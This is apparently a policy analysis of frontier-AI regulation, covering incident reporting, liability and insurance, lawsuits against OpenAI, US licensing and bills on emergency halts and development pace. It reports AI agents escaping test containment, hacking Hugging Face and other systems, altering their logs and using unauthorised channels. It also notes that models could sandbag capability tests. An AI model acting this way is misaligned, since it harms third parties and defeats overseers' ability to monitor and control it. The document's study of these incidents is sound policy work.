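| Wednesday 3 March | The EU's AI Office | Code of Practice, if the disruption to critical infrastructure is serious and irreversible |
| Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. | New York's Department of Financial Services; Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general | The two states' 72-hour rules |
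| Saturday 6 March | The AI Office, if it has not heard already | Code of Practice, for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Thursday 11 March | The AI Office, if it has not heard already | Code of Practice, for a death |
| Tuesday 16 March | California's Office of Emergency Services | California's 15-day rule |

Reporting deadlines do not all start at the same point. In Illinois, the deadline runs from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, and under the Code it runs from when the developer becomes aware of the model's involvement. A company with poor monitoring therefore has longer to report. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face until days after the attack, and a 72-hour deadline would have started only then.

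A signatory to the Code must also send the AI Office updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The American rules mainly cover the first notice.

The authorities' next steps differ even more. California's Office of Emergency Services can pass the report to other parts of government, but SB 53 gives it no power to switch the model off. From 2027, the office must also publish a yearly summary that does not identify the companies. The attorney general can sue if the developer reported late, misled the public or broke its own framework. The New York and Illinois laws work in much the same way. Even though a patient had died, a developer that followed its framework and reported on time would owe no fine under any of the three state laws.

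In Europe, the Commission could demand documents, test the model itself or through experts it appoints, and order the developer to reduce the risk. If necessary, it could restrict the model's sale or have it withdrawn from the EU market. Of the four regimes, only the EU's has a regulator that can act directly against a dangerous model.

If the hospital's staff restored the computers in time and nobody was hurt, California would probably not require a report. Its definition of a critical safety incident covers loss of control of a model or theft of its weights only if someone is killed or injured, and other harm only if it amounts to a catastrophe. The only category that doesn't require an injury is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

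The Hugging Face attack falls into this uncertain area. It injured nobody, but some agents altered their logs, and lawyers could dispute whether that "materially" raised the risk of a catastrophe. Aviation regulators learn a great deal from near misses, but the states' definitions leave many of them out, which is a serious weakness in laws meant to prevent disasters.

The European Act leaves a different gap because it does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market. Signatories to the Code agree to manage risks throughout development, but the research prototype that caused most of the damage at Hugging Face was never meant for sale, so its developer could challenge the Commission's authority over it.

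### A limit that developers set themselves

None of the four laws sets a maximum level of risk for a model. The three states require a developer to say how it identifies and addresses catastrophic risk, but they accept the developer's own answer. Under SB 53, if a company clearly stated that it would release a model with a 5% chance of contributing to a catastrophe, and it followed its procedures, the attorney general would have no obvious ground for a penalty.

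New York came closest to setting a real limit. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The amendments removed that ban and the higher fines. "Unreasonable" is vague, and developers could fairly complain that they would learn its meaning only in court, though courts regularly apply the same word to doctors, drivers and factories.

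The EU Code goes further than the state laws. Signatories define in advance the levels of risk they will accept, and may not proceed with a model whose risks they judge unacceptable. Developers still set these levels themselves, but the AI Office can question them, and the Act requires developers to reduce systemic risk whether or not they have signed the Code. A determined Commission could use these powers to establish a real limit case by case. It has been able to impose fines for only four months, too short a time to tell whether it will do so.

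This caution is defensible. Nobody can yet measure these risks reliably, so a numerical limit in a statute might prohibit harmless models or reassure people about dangerous ones. The defence is weaker for a standard such as "unreasonable risk", which needs no number.

The statutes also leave victims to seek compensation under other laws. New York and Illinois expressly bar private lawsuits under their acts, according to Wilson Sonsini. California's SB 53 contains no such express bar, but only the attorney general can seek its fines.

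All three could matter less if Congress acts. New York can accept federal rules in place of its own incident reports. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes a broader provision in Illinois, under which equivalent or stricter federal requirements could also replace the state's duties on audits and reducing catastrophic risk.

### Liability as a tool

Liability is the duty to pay for harm one has caused. It works without a regulator deciding in advance what is safe. A company that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to find the cheapest way to prevent it.

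Under negligence, the usual rule, a victim must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused a foreseeable harm. A lawyer might argue that a company was careless to skip $1 million of monitoring that would have removed a 1% chance of $500 million in damage, because the expected saving was $5 million. *When AI goes rogue*, in the Independent Tribune, reports that legal experts expect most civil suits over rogue agents to depend on negligence. They add that each new break-in makes the next one easier to foresee and therefore harder to excuse.

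Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. American courts apply this rule to unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, and to some defective products. The rule affects how much risky work a company does as well as how carefully it works. A developer that faces only negligence claims pays nothing for accidents that happen despite reasonable precautions, so it has no reason to run fewer risky experiments. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for those accidents too, and so would have to consider the remaining danger of each experiment.

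Courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) explains that companies care because a well-developed and fairly harsh body of law applies to products. In the test case, a federal judge in Florida in 2025 let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, whose chatbot allegedly contributed to a 14-year-old's suicide. The ruling did not decide who was responsible, and it does not bind courts elsewhere.

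Europe is moving faster on this point. A new EU directive on product liability treats software, including AI, as a product, and member states must apply it to products sold after 9 December 2026. Victims do not have to prove carelessness. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a judge may presume that the product was defective or that it caused the harm. Only individuals can claim, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use the directive. In 2025, the European Commission abandoned a companion proposal on fault-based claims over AI.

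### When liability fails

The economist Steven Shavell compared liability with regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability has the advantage when companies understand their risks better than a regulator does. It also saves administrative costs, since courts need to act only after an accident. It works badly when the harm could exceed what the company owns, or when the company is likely to escape a lawsuit.

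For example, suppose a precaution costs $60 million and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. It prevents $500 million of expected harm, so the developer should take it. But if the developer owns only $10 billion, it can lose no more than that. The precaution then saves its shareholders only $50 million in expected losses, so they are better off not spending the $60 million.

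A company rich enough to pay the full $100 billion might make the same choice. If there is only a one in ten chance that victims sue and win, the precaution again saves it $50 million.

Frontier developers are now so valuable that their inability to pay damages is less of a problem than it used to be. Anthropic, for example, could in principle pay for almost any industrial accident in history. But its shares would collapse after a disaster, just when victims needed the money. The worst AI disasters could also be far larger than industrial accidents. If an engineered pandemic killed a million people, and a court valued each life at $10 million, roughly the figure American agencies use when they assess safety rules, the damages would be $10 trillion, far more than any company could pay.

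Victims would also have to prove that the attack would not have succeeded without the model, often with no record of the attacker's exchanges with it. The maker of a biological weapon may have used a downloaded model, several textbooks and a friend's advice. Proof is particularly hard with open-weight models, since the developer keeps no logs of how other people use them.

Victims may choose not to sue even when they have an obvious claim. Hugging Face knew who had attacked it, had detailed evidence and could point to laws against unauthorised access to computers. Instead of suing, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, publicly demanded that OpenAI release the agents' records to researchers and make a $100 million commitment, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. A company may have good reasons not to sue a powerful firm in its own industry,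 but that decision does not protect later victims.

For AGI-level risks, these conditions mostly favour regulation. Liability applies only after the harm is done, and it needs working courts, surviving victims and a solvent defendant. Developers understand their models better than officials do, which still favours liability to some extent. Shavell thought that using both was generally better than relying on either alone. They work well together here because rules can focus on the few harms too large for a company to pay for, leaving liability to cover the many ordinary harms that no legislator foresaw.

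### What compulsory insurance could add

A government could reduce the problem of limited assets by making developers buy insurance. Suppose the company with $10 billion must carry $30 billion of cover. At a fair price, the premium would be about $300 million a year without the precaution and $150 million with it. The developer would save $150 million by spending $60 million, so it would take the precaution. An insurer would have a reason to inspect the company because its own money would be at stake. Unlike a state agency, it could raise the premium the next day.

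This works only if the insurer can tell whether the developer is careful. Otherwise it must charge every developer the same premium, and insurance makes matters worse, because a developer whose own assets are no longer at stake has even less reason to take precautions. Insurers have almost no record of claims for rogue agents, whereas they price car insurance from millions of past accidents. One flaw in a popular model could also produce claims from thousands of customers at once.

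American law requires nuclear reactor operators to buy $500 million of private insurance per site and to contribute to a shared pool if an accident costs more, for a total of about $16 billion. The shared pool gives each operator a financial interest in its competitors' safety, which frontier AI developers currently lack. But the law also caps the industry's liability at that total, so the public carries the risk of anything worse. Few insurers would join a similar scheme for AI without a cap, though a cap would again mean that developers and insurers would not have to account for the full cost of the largest harms.

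None of the four AI laws requires insurance. Requiring it would probably help most with medium-sized incidents, such as attacks on companies or hospitals, and it would give developers a reason to pay for the kind of testing that grants now support.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

In the most important case so far, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's operating company in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that the company assured the public that it kept such tests under strict control.

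According to California's complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Stanciuc's *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (2026) lists some of the others, including agents taking data from Australian government websites and gaining administrator access to the system that stores OpenAI's own passwords.

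Yet the complaint's title page cites two much older kinds of law instead of SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. The state could still use breaches of other statutes as part of its unfair competition claim. But its choice of title-page claims fits the gaps in SB 53, which barely covers an attack that injured nobody and allows only modest fines.

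Applying older laws to AI developers has its own difficulties. MLex (2026), a legal news service, reports that some observers think consumer protection law is a poor fit for internal tests of a model that nobody could buy. The claim that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices avoids much of this problem, because OpenAI described those practices to its customers. Public nuisance law is more flexible but slow. Californian cities and counties used it against lead paint makers in a case that began in 2000 and ended with a $305 million settlement in 2019.

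The state wants a court order that would make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. It also wants OpenAI to return money it improperly obtained and surrender any profits from the violations, and it wants each defendant to pay $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalty would be $400,000. If it instead counted each person the company misled, the total could reach billions. In either case, the court order matters more for safety because it could cover how OpenAI designs its tests.

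OpenAI argues publicly that California has singled it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. Its spokesperson, quoted in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), pointed to the reports the company has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. Other developers' agents did break into outside systems during tests in 2026, so OpenAI is right that others have had the problem too. But this is a better reason to sue those developers than to excuse OpenAI, and it may even hurt the company by showing that the danger was well known.

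The case has also tested whether the state can get information that OpenAI does not want to give. Bonta's office had served the company with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI replied with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. METR and Redwood could have done nothing about such a reply, but a state can ask a judge to order the company to hand over more. That may take months or years.

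A private suit came first, on 29 September, when a nonprofit law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in the same court. The group sued in its own name, not on behalf of a class of victims. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST claims that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law by knowingly accessing, or causing its agents to access, Hugging Face's systems without permission.

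OpenAI cannot defend itself by arguing that its agents acted on their own, because a California law in force since January 2026 bars a company that developed or used an AI system from using as a defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes LASST's version of this principle, that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents". The company may still dispute what it knew and could have foreseen, but the dates in LASST's complaint are damaging. According to the complaint, agents seized control of an internal software tool on 26 June, and OpenAI took the tool offline on 5 July. It resumed the tests two days later, and the attack on Hugging Face began within days.

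The weakest part of LASST's case is its right to sue, because it was not the company that OpenAI's agents attacked. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief regulators and the public about the incident. California's supreme court accepted a comparable argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the claim is not hopeless. LASST seeks court orders and its legal fees, but no damages. One of the orders would forbid OpenAI from accessing computers without authorisation through its agents. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". No court has yet ruled on the substance of either case.

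Florida sued OpenAI in June over ChatGPT's effects on users. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) lists claims of product liability, negligence and deceptive trade practices. The complaint from the Florida Attorney General's Office also seeks to hold Altman personally liable, which would affect a decision-maker who might not mind a fine on the company. According to Bot Mutiny, Florida asked the court on 28 September for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. Granting the order would make such oversight a condition of building a model, which none of the three state AI laws does.

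## How would a government block or slow a dangerous model?

A government can block a model by refusing to allow its release or by ordering the developer to withdraw it. It can slow development by limiting how fast models improve, or by making developers wait before they use one model to build the next. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and pressed OpenAI to limit the release of others, although Congress had not passed a law for this purpose. Three proposals from members of Congress would write such powers into law.

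### What Washington did in June

The text of the executive order that President Trump signed early that month was mild. It called for a framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. It also set up a clearinghouse where companies could work with the government on software flaws. Just Security, a law and policy publication, notes that both schemes are voluntary and that the order expressly creates no licensing requirement. Trump could not have created one without authority from an existing statute or a new one from Congress.

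On 12 June, the Commerce Department used its existing powers to place export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and its public version, Claude Fable 5. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone. An online service cannot easily tell which users are foreign, so a ban on foreign users can work as a ban on everyone. The models returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

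On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that the federal government had vetted. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk-intelligence company RANE, says OpenAI did this under pressure from the administration. OpenAI said that such a process should not become "the long-term default", but that cooperating was the best way to reach a wider release. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concludes from this that officials were applying a new policy to the whole industry rather than singling out Anthropic.

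An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, takes the same view. The June order does not require permission before a release, but a developer that has seen a competitor lose its two best products for 19 days will probably treat an official request as an order. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* also calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says its author predicted an involuntary approval system when Trump signed the order.

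The description is fair, though it rests on two cases, and no developer has tested the government's authority by refusing. Just Security expected courts to stop any compulsory permit scheme with no basis in statute. A developer might therefore win in court, but it could lose months of sales while waiting for a ruling.

### Power without a published standard

According to the Center for American Progress, the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* had already described a pattern of intervening without clear rules in particular companies.

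This secrecy makes the power less useful for safety. If officials had published the reason for withdrawing Fable 5, other developers could have checked their own models for the same problem. Anthropic's engineers would have known what to fix, and outsiders could have judged whether the model was any safer when it returned on 1 July.

It also makes safety decisions hard to tell apart from political ones. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models but calls this system "arbitrary". Some people suspected that officials were punishing Anthropic for trying to limit military uses of Claude. The suspicion may be wrong, but officials could have answered it with a written standard and a test result. An appeal would have done more, because officials would have had to justify the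 decision to someone who could overturn it.

### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main federal proposals of late 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
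| Sponsors | Rep. Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats) and Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| At what stage | The July version allowed suspension during development or deployment | Before release | Before internal use and before release |
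| Against what standard | No binding federal safety standard | The conditions for approval | Safety standards set by the government |
| Who can stop a release | The government | The government, by withholding approval | The Commerce Secretary |
| When the powers start | No date in Hashim and colleagues' comparison | No date in Hashim and colleagues' comparison | Emergency orders almost immediately; most other measures after 18 months |
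| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three. Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the original on 23 July with four cosponsors from both parties. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes it as the core of a 269-page discussion draft that had appeared seven weeks earlier. According to her news release, carried by Targeted News Service, Trahan published a summary of her revised version on 19 November, with the full text to follow. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

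Its main weakness is that the government could block a model without a binding standard for which models are too dangerous. How serious this is depends on the definitions in the final text. The July bill, published as Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), required a catastrophic risk to be foreseeable and material, and set the same thresholds for deaths, injuries and property damage as California's SB 53. If the revision keeps this definition and ties the blocking power to it, a court could at least ask whether the government had evidence of such a risk.

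The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on 3 December, would create a licensing system in which a developer could not release an advanced model without approval. The model would stay unreleased for as long as the government was slow or undecided. Under a power to block, by contrast, a developer can release a model unless the government acts in time. Hashim and colleagues say the Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. It could improve on that approach if it gave developers published conditions, a deadline for each decision and a right of appeal.

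Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest proposal. It would test models before companies use them internally and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That would matter to a victim in Hugging Face's position, who would have to prove carelessness under ordinary negligence law. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, adds that the bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, impose civil penalties for violations, and reserve the emergency power for a "serious and immediate danger".

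The drawback is that most of these measures would start 18 months after the bill passed. If Congress passed it on 1 March 2027, they would start in September 2028. A developer that released a major model every four months would release four in the meantime. Some delay is hard to avoid, since an agency normally has to propose a rule, consider public comments and prepare to defend the rule in court. But the emergency power would start long before the standards, so for about a year and a half the government could again halt models without published criteria. Congress could reduce this problem by writing a provisional standard into the bill.

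The treatment of state law in federal proposals has changed quickly. As of July, the FRONTIER Act would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that combined a duty of care and a power to block models with an override of state AI laws. None of the three current proposals would displace stronger state laws. Jacobs calls her bill "a floor – not a ceiling", so a developer would still have to meet all its current obligations in California, New York and Illinois.

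None of the proposals is close to passing. A new Congress meets in January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any unpassed bill. The SAFE AI Act is the only one with a Republican sponsor.

### Government testers or private ones

The SAFE AI Act differs from the other two in who does the testing. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that supported the July FRONTIER Act, argues in a statement collected by Capitol Releases that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. He wants a competitive market of private verifiers who are accountable for real-world results. Verifiers could change their tests in a week, whereas an agency might need a year to change a rule.

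The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out a problem with this idea in its comments on a similar blueprint. There are only about five frontier developers, and the private assessors would have to start from scratch. At that scale, it says, government testing could be faster and more independent. Competition among verifiers is also risky with so few customers. If developers choose and pay their verifiers, a verifier that fails one model could lose a fifth of its possible market, and competing verifiers would notice.

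Government testers have no such customers to lose, but the state has to hire them. The institute warns that an approval requirement binds developers only to the extent that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, can keep up. If five developers each submitted four models a year, and each review took 15 specialists 30 days, CAISI would have one or two reviews under way at a time and need about 25 specialists. If each developer also submitted 20 internal versions a year, CAISI would need about 120 more. A government could afford either number, though it would have to compete with the developers for the same people.

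Government testing, with private specialists such as METR under contract, looks like the better choice while only a handful of companies are at the frontier. The case for it would be weaker if dozens of companies got there.

### One model from training to release

A licence for release would leave much of a model's use unexamined. Suppose a developer trains a model in the spring of 2029, after all the SAFE AI Act's duties have taken effect. The developer then uses 1,000 copies for its own research while it prepares to sell the model.

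| Date | What the developer does | With a licence for release only | With tests before internal use too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Starts training | No review | Any limits on computing or growth already apply |
| 1 June | Finishes training and wants to use 1,000 copies internally | No review; internal use begins | Government evaluators test the model first |
| 1 August | Applies to release it | Review begins | Evaluators add evidence from two months of internal use |
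| 31 August | Receives a decision | Releases the model, or keeps using it internally | Releases it, or fixes what the evaluators found |

Under the release-only licence, the 1,000 copies run for 91 days before anyone outside the company has to make a decision. If they run around the clock, they work about 2.2 million hours, or more than 1,000 years of full-time human work. Refusing the licence on 31 August would not undo harm done during that time: a thief could steal the weights, an employee could misuse the model, or the copies could break into other systems or leave flaws in the code or training data for the next model.

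A developer that was refused approval would lose sales, but it could continue its research and use the model to build a successor. Slow or uncertain approval would give developers a reason to keep their most capable models to themselves.

Restricting a model's release does not prevent it from causing harm during internal tests, as the Hugging Face attack showed. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack from inside OpenAI's tests, weeks after officials had limited who outside the company could use GPT-5.6. Most of the attack came from a prototype that would never have needed a release licence.

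*Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor of the bill, wanted to add containment rules because of the incident. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI has also called for more visibility into internal use and clearly defined government powers to respond, according to the institute. The July FRONTIER Act already provided some basis for such measures, since its definition of catastrophic risk covered a model's development, storage and use as well as its deployment.

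Testing before internal use is hard to require because internal use has no obvious starting date. Engineers try out unfinished versions throughout training, and requiring a government test of each one would halt their work. A better trigger for testing would be an increase in what the model can do or reach. For example, a developer might need a test before it ran more than 100 copies at once, connected them to the internet or let them change the code that trains its next model. The exact number matters less than having a point that engineers and inspectors can both recognise.

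### Emergency halts

Some dangers will appear only after a model has passed its tests, so a government also needs a way to stop a model already in use. In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026). It would also let the government order a risky model shut down or restricted (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026).

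Requiring this ability in advance is sensible, because a company can't fully obey an order to stop if it doesn't know where all its agents are running. OpenAI, for instance, took days to find evidence that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. An emergency law should also make the company preserve a copy of the model and its records. When OpenAI shut down the prototype, it stopped the danger but also prevented METR and Redwood from rerunning the test to find the cause.

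Halts work best on closed models, which run on computers that the developer controls or rents. The withdrawal of Fable 5 shows that a government can remove such a model from sale quickly. A government cannot recall an open-weight model once thousands of people have downloaded it, so any check has to come before publication. An agent that has copied itself to someone else's computers presents the same problem.

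### Limits on the pace of development

Pace rules govern how quickly one generation of models follows another, whereas approvals and halts apply to one model at a time. The pace matters more as AI systems take over the work of building their successors. If each model speeds up the creation of the next, testers may have less and less time to understand any of them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei notes that AI models could hardly program four years earlier and now do most of the programming at the leading developers. He compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree.

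In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, co-founders and chief scientists, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, they want the US government to support international work on technical and institutional tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. Because they are asking for the means to slow down, a person could sign without believing that a slowdown should start now. The statement is unusual because many of the signers do the work that these tools would slow.

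One bill written in response, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can research and develop later models by themselves. It would give the government information without limiting anyone. The SAFE AI Act would go much further by letting CAISI require a developer to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs to development. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

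To limit capability growth, CAISI would need a reliable measure of capability. Suppose a developer's best model can complete tasks of up to 10 hours, and CAISI allows that length to double at most every six months. After six months, the limit is 20 hours. If the test can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, a new model that scores 18 hours might manage anything from 9 to 36. If CAISI acted only when it was certain of a violation, it would have to wait for a score above 40 hours, four times the old level. If the developer instead had to prove that it was within the limit, its model would have to score 10 hours or less, so the developer could not improve it at all.

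A growth limit would also make developers want their models to do badly on capability tests, whereas they now want them to do well. Models that can recognise a test make this problem worse. CAISI would need its own secret tests and enough time to get the best performance out of each model.

Inputs are easier to count, especially computing, because chips and electricity use leave physical traces. But developers keep finding ways to do more with the same amount of computing. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, a fixed limit would allow the equivalent of three times as much computing each year as the year before. To hold that growth to a doubling, the regulator would have to lower the limit by a third each year. It would also have to separate computing used for research from computing used for serving customers, since the same chips can do both.

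Human oversight is the hardest of these to define. Suppose the law requires a person to approve every change to the code that trains a company's next model, and 1,000 AI agents each propose 10 changes a day. A team of 20 reviewers working eight hours would have less than a minute for each change, so the company would comply with the law while hardly overseeing anything. Giving each change 10 minutes would take more than 200 reviewers. A useful rule would therefore have to measure how much time reviewers spend, how often they reject something, and whether they catch faults that an inspector has planted.

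In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei proposed a simpler measure that would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. His plan also includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training, but he opposes a general pause.

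The effect of the wait depends on how long it takes to build each generation of models. If a developer builds a new model every 120 days, and uses each one to start work on the next as soon as it is ready, a wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen the cycle to between 180 and 210 days, reducing three generations a year to about two. The real slowdown would be smaller, because staff could continue the work with the older model while they waited.

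What happens during the wait matters more than its length. OpenAI's agents were using unauthorised message boards in May, about two months before they attacked Hugging Face. In a wait of 60 to 90 days, testers might discover similar behaviour, but only if they ran many copies of the new model together and watched them closely. If the developer left the model switched off, nobody would learn anything about it.

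A regulator would also have to define "much stronger". If the wait applied only to improvements above 20%, a developer could make four successive improvements of 15%, gain about 75% in total and never wait. Measuring each model against the last one that completed a wait would prevent this. Inspectors would also need dependable records of which models had worked on which code, but some of OpenAI's agents tried to alter their logs.

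A waiting period is easier to enforce than a limit on how much a model can improve, because days are easy to count. It also doesn't cap the improvement, so if the regulator guesses wrong, the rule would delay models by weeks rather than rule out a whole class of them. Of the proposed pace rules, it looks like the best to try first.

Amodei's support for such rules has not always matched his company's proposals. In October, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judges the draft much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and says it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. The November plan is stronger, and Anthropic's next requests to Congress will show how firmly the company supports it.

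### Would such powers do more harm than good?

Delay is the most immediate drawback. Lawfare has published an argument that innovation is cumulative, so slower progress now also means fewer tools, cures and fixes later. RANE warns that the June interventions could help Chinese developers catch up and win foreign customers. A late release can also reduce safety if the model would have helped people find and fix flaws in their software.

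Staged access can reduce the harm caused by delay. During a review, vetted hospitals, researchers and software maintainers could use a model before the general public, much as selected organisations received GPT-5.6 first. The objection to delay is stronger when a licence covers only release, because the public waits while the developer's own research continues at full speed, and gets little of the extra time for safety that might justify the wait.

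Other critics are more worried about political power. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that an administration able to block a developer's revenue can extract concessions. The first conditions might serve the public, but later ones could control what a model may say, as the Chinese government already does. The events of June make this a serious concern.

They also show that refusing to pass a licensing law does not prevent the abuse, because the administration acted without one. A statute could restrict officials to evidence of catastrophic risk, forbid them to consider a model's political opinions, and require written reasons that a judge can review. If the evidence is secret, a judge with security clearance could examine it. For these protections to work, Congress would also have to stop officials from using export controls to get around them, because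 otherwise the Commerce Department could block a model that already had a licence.

The weakness of present tests is a harder objection to answer. Suppose 10 out of 200 models are dangerous, and a test catches 80% of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. It would flag 8 dangerous models and 19 safe ones, and miss 2 dangerous ones. Fewer than a third of the flagged models would be dangerous. Automatically banning every flagged model would do a lot of damage by blocking the 19 safe ones, and the 2 dangerous models that passed might get more trust than they should.

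A regulator could treat a flag as a reason to study a model more closely, and ban the model only if further evidence supports a ban. It could also begin with safeguards that inspectors can check directly, without a perfect theory of AI behaviour. For example, they can check whether a test environment connects to the internet, whether agents can edit their own logs, and whether an alarm reaches someone who can stop the test. METR and Redwood found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system in three weeks. Binding standards for such safeguards would be justified now, but standards for a model's overall level of risk need better science.

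Finally, Lawfare warns that early rules may entrench established companies, which are best able to comply. A high threshold protects most small firms. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July FRONTIER Act used the same compute threshold as the three state laws. A start-up that can afford to train a model above that threshold can probably afford to have it reviewed. But a start-up with only one model may run out of money while officials consider its application, whereas Google can live on its other products. A fixed deadline for each decision would therefore help small developers most.

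## Can regulators make the richest developers comply?

A regulator can make a very rich developer comply if breaking a rule costs the company more than it gains and the company thinks it will probably be caught. The largest fines under American state laws are too small to deter a frontier developer because they are tiny compared with its revenue. The EU's maximum fines are large enough, but the European Commission has few people to detect violations.

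### What a fine costs a $30 billion company

Suppose a developer has $30 billion in yearly revenue and gains $250 million by skipping a required step, perhaps because it can release a model a few weeks sooner. The last column of the table shows how likely a fine must be for the expected fine to exceed that gain.

| Maximum fine | Cost to this developer | Chance of a fine needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
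| California's SB 53: $1 million per violation | $1 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| New York and Illinois, for repeat violations: $3 million | $3 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| EU AI Act, for withholding information: 1% of turnover | $300 million | 83% |
| EU AI Act, for breaking its main duties: 3% | $900 million | 28% |
| EU data protection law: 4% | $1.2 billion | 21% |
| EU Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms: 6% | $1.8 billion | 14% |

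A $1 million fine takes back 0.4% of the gain. California would have to prove 250 separate violations to remove all of it.

The EU figures are upper limits, and regulators rarely impose the maximum. If the Commission typically fined companies a third of the maximum, the perceived chance of a fine needed to make a developer comply would rise from 28% to 83%. Delay also weakens a fine. At a discount rate of 10%, a $900 million fine paid four years from now is worth about $615 million today, so the perceived chance would need to be 41%.

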